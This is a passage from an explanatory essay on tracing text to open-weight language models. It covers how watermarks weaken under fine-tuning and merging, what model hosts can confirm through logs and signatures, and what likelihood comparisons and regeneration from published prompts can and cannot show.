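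The marks fade fastest in the subject of the new training, so fine-tuning on mathematics does less harm in the table, where the test texts were news articles. Scharff and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 with a stricter false positive rate of 1 percent. Detection of the trained-in mark fell from about 98 percent to between 15 and 25 percent on texts in the subject of the fine-tuning, and to between 28 and 40 percent on other texts. Detection of GaussMark fell from about 89 to 34 percent when the marked model was merged in equal parts with the unmarked one.

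Training a model on the mark for longer helps the mark survive later training somewhat. Gloaguen and colleagues taught the small model GPT-2 a red-green mark with 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 further steps on web text, detection was 63 percent instead of 47, at a 1 percent false positive rate. For a version trained from the start only on marked text, detection was still 91 percent after 2,500 steps on mathematics, compared with 48 percent for the usual method. Doing this with a large model would be expensive.

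Scharff and colleagues address the merging problem by mixing the marked copy with the unmarked original at each training step and training the mixture to have the mark. The copy's share of the mixture varies at random from 10 to 100 percent. The copy learns a mark strong enough to survive dilution, and it writes no worse than a copy trained in the usual way. In merges by one common method, detection rose by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Merging two fine-tuned versions restored some of the mark, since the merged model tested positive more often than either version.

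That is real progress, but merging is probably an easier problem to solve than fine-tuning. The method was not designed to withstand fine-tuning, and each fine-tuned model still has a weak watermark until someone merges it. A user who wants to remove the watermark can keep fine-tuning. The main experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, and the method has not yet been applied to SynthID-Text.

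Puccetti's study for the European Commission suggests "structural marking" for open-weight models, which it treats as a separate category from watermarks. It also warns that individuals can fine-tune the models they download. Marks in the weights are useful when people run a model unchanged or compress it, but a developer that adopts them still can't conclude from a negative result that a text didn't come from its model. The Code of Practice can't solve this problem because, as Hijazi notes, a provider can't enforce a watermark once someone has downloaded the weights.

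### What a host can confirm

Many people use open-weight models through a host, a company that runs them on its own servers. The host can do everything the provider of a closed model can. It can log responses, sign them, attach credentials to files and add a watermark as it draws the tokens. If it offers its own chatbot to people in the EU, the marking duty applies to that chatbot even though another company developed the model.

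A host's evidence covers only its own service. If the host searches a complete log and doesn't find the passage, another host, or someone at home, may still have generated it with the same weights. A positive result is more useful because a signed response proves that the host's service sent the text. Readers still have to trust the host about which model it ran, unless the host uses the trusted hardware described earlier.

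Some companies both develop and host models. Mistral, for example, runs a chatbot and publishes the weights of some of its models. It could truthfully deny that its chatbot sent our passage even if someone had generated the passage by running the same model on a laptop. Such a company should therefore deny only that its service sent a text, not that its model wrote it.

### What the developer can confirm

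Without a log or a watermark, the developer can still calculate how probable a text is under its model and compare that with the text's probability under other models. Unlike a watermark test, this comparison needs no secret key, so anyone with the weights can repeat it.

Suppose model A gives the tokens of our passage an average probability of 0.50 and model B gives them 0.45. (The average here is the geometric mean, because the probabilities multiply.) Over 400 tokens the passage is

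$$\left(\frac{0.50}{0.45}\right)^{400} \approx 2 \times 10^{18}$$

times as probable under A as under B. If those were the only two candidates, the matter would be settled. But suppose a hobbyist has fine-tuned A on similar texts, and the new version gives the tokens an average of 0.52. The passage is then about 6 million times as probable under the hobbyist's model as under A. The developer of A can't compare its model with every descendant, some of which exist only on private computers. It can say that the passage fits its model better than the others it tested, and that a relative of the model may fit better still.

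The calculation is less reliable when the prompt is unknown. A question about a medicine makes that medicine's name much more likely in the answer, so without the question, the model may assign a low probability to text it generated. Human writing can also score well if it is conventional enough, and a famous text that the model has memorised will score extremely well. The calculation can narrow down a list of candidate models, but unlike GaussMark or a red-green test, it has no fixed false positive rate.

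The person who posted the text can offer much better evidence than the developer can. If they publish the exact model version, the full prompt, the settings and the random seed, anyone can download the same weights and try to regenerate the passage. A word-for-word match would show that the model produces this text from this prompt, and readers could check whether the prompt already contained it. Differences between machines can prevent a match, so a failed attempt wouldn't disprove the claim. A match wouldn't show who first ran the model or when.
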